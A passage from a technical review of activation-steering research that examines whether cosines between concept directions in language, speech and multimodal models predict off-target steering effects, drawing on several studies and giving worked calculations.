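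The off-target effects rose roughly linearly with the cosine between the two directions in all three models (p < 0.001). In the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, the shift averaged about 10 percentage points for the most aligned pairs. Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern, somewhat more weakly. The relation persisted through the whole network, since every layer comes after the embedding table.

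Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the test in the residual stream. They added each direction at one layer, scaled to 33% of the activation's length. They added it only at the two places in the prompt where the rated word appears, because adding a vector at the last token could force an answer. The cosine again predicted the sign and size of the spillover.

The spillover was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 3-billion one, but the effect on the intended scale was also smaller, by a factor of about ten. The formula predicts only the ratio of the two effects, so a weak spillover in a large model is not evidence that its concepts are more separate. Measuring effects in probabilities can also hide them. A small change $x$ in log-odds changes a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)x$, which is 0.25$x$ at even odds but only 0.02$x$ when the model is 98% sure. In one small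 Qwen model, many spillovers looked like zero for this reason until Kozlowski and Boutyline measured them in log-odds.

Neither study rules out that the spillover comes from an inference the model has learned, rather than from the angle between the directions. In Gemma-3 12B, the cosines between scales correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in human ratings. People tend to consider beautiful things kind, and a model trained on their writing may have learned to infer one from the other. Moving "winter" towards beautiful could then make it kinder through an inference in later layers, even if the two directions were perpendicular. To test this, a researcher could remove the beautiful direction's component along kind and steer with what is left. Most of the spillover should disappear if the angle causes it, but if the spillover remains, the cosine predicts it without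 causing it.

### Emotions that miss their target in speech

Kuli steered the speech model Moshi with its directions for angry, happy, sad and surprised speech. Moshi read out 720 emotionally neutral sentences while Kuli added one direction at three layers, and a separate classifier scored the emotion in the audio. Because the words were fixed, only the delivery could change. The table gives the average probabilities; the classifier assigned the remainder to other labels.

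| Steering towards | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprised | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.635 |
| Angry | 0.177 | 0.328 | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.042 |
| Happy | 0.007 | 0.481 | 0.057 | 0.276 | 0.018 |
| Sad | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.650 | 0.015 | 0.134 |
| Surprised | 0.002 | 0.463 | 0.186 | 0.136 | 0.013 |

Steering towards anger or surprise produced speech that sounded happy more than any other emotion, while steering towards sadness produced sad speech. Steering with four random directions at the same strength left the speech mostly neutral. Kuli explains the result by the angles between the emotion directions. When the speakers changed, only the sad direction was clearly closer to its counterpart from the other speakers than to the direction for any other emotion.

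I think the angles explain less than that. Happy had the smallest margin, 0.01, and still reached its target. Angry was closest to surprise, yet steering towards angry produced happy-sounding speech.

One reason is that unsteered speech already scored 0.163 for happy and almost nothing for anger or surprise. Relative to that baseline, steering towards anger multiplied the angry score by more than a hundred, the surprise score by about twenty and the happy score by two, which is the order the cosines predict.

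The same calculation fails for surprise. Steering towards surprise about doubled the angry score, from 0.001 to 0.002, although steering towards anger had raised the surprise score twentyfold. The cosine between anger and surprise is the same whichever one Moshi is steered towards, so it cannot account for this difference. Part of the difference may come from Moshi's limited ability to sound angry. When Kuli had Moshi reproduce real recordings, the angry ones kept only 40% of their angry score, compared with 77% for surprise.

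Kuli also changed the angles between the directions and steered again, which is a better test than comparing four emotions. Removing half of the component that angry, happy and surprised share would lower the cosine between angry and happy from 0.69 to roughly 0.2, if both contain equal amounts of it. When steering towards anger, removing half raised the angry score from 0.18 to 0.29 and cut the happy score from 0.33 to 0.16, so the speech scored higher for anger than for happiness. Removing all of it reduced the angry score to 0.02. Steering towards surprise got worse with any removal, and steering towards sadness barely changed, since the sad direction contains little of the component. The overlap therefore caused some of the confusion between anger and happiness, but it also contributed much of what made the speech sound angry.

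### Steering images with vectors from text

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the cosine between a concept's text vector and its image vector predicts how well each vector steers output in the other medium. They steered three models that generate both text and images, and a judge model compared each steered output with an unsteered one. They measured recovery, which is the success of a transferred vector divided by the success of the vector extracted from the medium being steered.

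Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, cosine and recovery had a rank correlation of 0.38 and a linear correlation of 0.22, which accounts for only 5% of the variance. The 63 combinations cover just seven concepts. The correlation was much stronger, at 0.76, for text vectors applied to images in the model UniAR.

A weak correlation is not surprising, because recovery compares each vector over its own range of usable strengths, and Zeng and colleagues found that transferred vectors could be used at higher strengths. To first order, a vector with a cosine of 0.47 to the ideal direction matches that direction's effect at 2.1 times the strength. Recovery can therefore be close to 1 at a moderate cosine.

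Extra strength cannot plausibly explain the results for Emu3.5, where the cosines were close to 0 for every concept except colour. On average, text vectors still steered its images 1.10 times as well as image vectors did. The image vectors were weak, with a success score of 0.44 at middle layers compared with 0.83 in UniAR. If an image vector is a poor guide to what changes the images, its angle to the text vector is a poor guide to the text vector's effect. In the formula, $g\cdot v$ is small and the second term dominates.

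### Unreliable effects and different routes to the same one

Steering often fails even on its intended target. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, with 500 questions for each. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would respond well: how closely the individual activation differences aligned with their average, and how clearly examples with and without the behaviour separated along the vector. Each measure involves only one concept, so a researcher can check both before interpreting any cosine between concepts.

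This unreliability makes small spillovers hard to detect. If the effects on single questions are roughly normally distributed and a third of them are in the wrong direction, the average effect is 0.43 standard deviations. At a cosine of 0.1, the first-order prediction of the effect on another concept is a tenth of that. With the same spread, it would take more than 2,000 questions to place the average two standard errors from zero.

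The thesis also compared vectors for the same behaviour extracted with seven kinds of prompt. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors worked about equally well on average, and mostly on the same behaviours. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and for some pairs of prompt types they were negatively correlated. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore have similar average effects, as in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, but change the answers to different questions.

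### Interference from many small overlaps

Steering along one feature affects the readings of all the others at once. Miller and colleagues derived an upper limit on the resulting error in the output. The part due to the push depends on

$$\delta^2\sum_{k\neq j}\cos^2(f_j,f_k)$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the push along feature $f_j$. Many tiny overlaps can add up. For the 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B, random directions would give a typical cosine of only 0.02 but a sum of about 28. The combined change in the other readings (the square root of the sum of their squares) is then 5.3 times the push itself. At the minimum set by the Welch bound, it would still be 5.2. Later layers might ignore most of these changes, for instance if they respond only to readings above a threshold, and an upper limit does not show how large the error actually is.

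Miller and colleagues tested whether less overlap gives cleaner interventions by swapping one first name for another inside Gemma 2 2B. Combining 12 name features with 30 arithmetic problems gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time with no penalty on overlap and 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty, while arithmetic accuracy stayed about the same.

Less overlap between features did not always mean less interference. Overlap fell steadily as the penalty rose, but at the two middle settings the rest of the answer changed more than it did with no penalty. Each setting also had its own features and its own fine-tuned model, so it is hard to attribute the differences to angles alone.

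Making directions more perpendicular can also remove meaning. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embedding table, the correlation between words' positions on the scales and human ratings fell by about 20%.

Whether an overlap matters on ordinary text depends on how often the two features occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two features as

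$$I_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine, $\pi$ is how often both features are active at once, and $M$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features with a cosine of 0.05 that are active together on half of all tokens interfere 50 times as much as two with a cosine of 0.5 that coincide on one token in a thousand, if $M$ is the same. Steering bypasses $\pi$, because a researcher can add fear to a recipe or a tax form. A spillover under steering therefore shows that later layers can respond to the overlap, but not that the overlap affects the model's usual output.

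### Why successful emotion vectors do not validate the map

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 35 emotion vectors, one at a time. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. For half of the activities, they added a vector, scaled to 0.5 times the typical activation length, to the model's activations on those activities. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the effect on scores correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector's readings had predicted the model's preferences before steering.

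This is good evidence that the vectors affect behaviour in ways that fit their names. But the experiment measures only each vector's effect on preference and doesn't compare the vectors with each other. To first order, it measures $g\cdot v_i$ for each emotion, which is one coordinate of the map and probably close to valence. Fear and anger could lower preference equally whether their vectors were nearly identical or perpendicular.

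The cosines could even change a lot without changing the steering effects. Suppose that the vector for blissful is (1, 0), the vector for hostile is (−1, 0), and only the first coordinate affects preference. Their cosine is −1. If extraction added 2 to the second coordinate of both, they would become (1, 2) and (−1, 2), with a cosine of 0.6. Adding either vector without normalising it would still change preference as much as before.

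Sofroniew and colleagues report some evidence that related emotions share effects. They multiplied the emotion vectors by the model's output matrix to estimate which tokens each vector makes more likely. "Trem", the start of "tremble", was among the top five for both "afraid" and "nervous". This estimate skips the later layers, and a few shared tokens are not enough to test a whole table of distances.

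A full test would steer with each of the 35 vectors and score the output for all 35 emotions. That gives 1,190 off-target effects to compare with 595 cosines, because each pair of emotions has one cosine but two effects, such as fear on anxiety and anxiety on fear. The cosine cannot explain any reliable difference between these two effects when steering strength is equal and the effects are measured relative to each emotion's effect on its own score.
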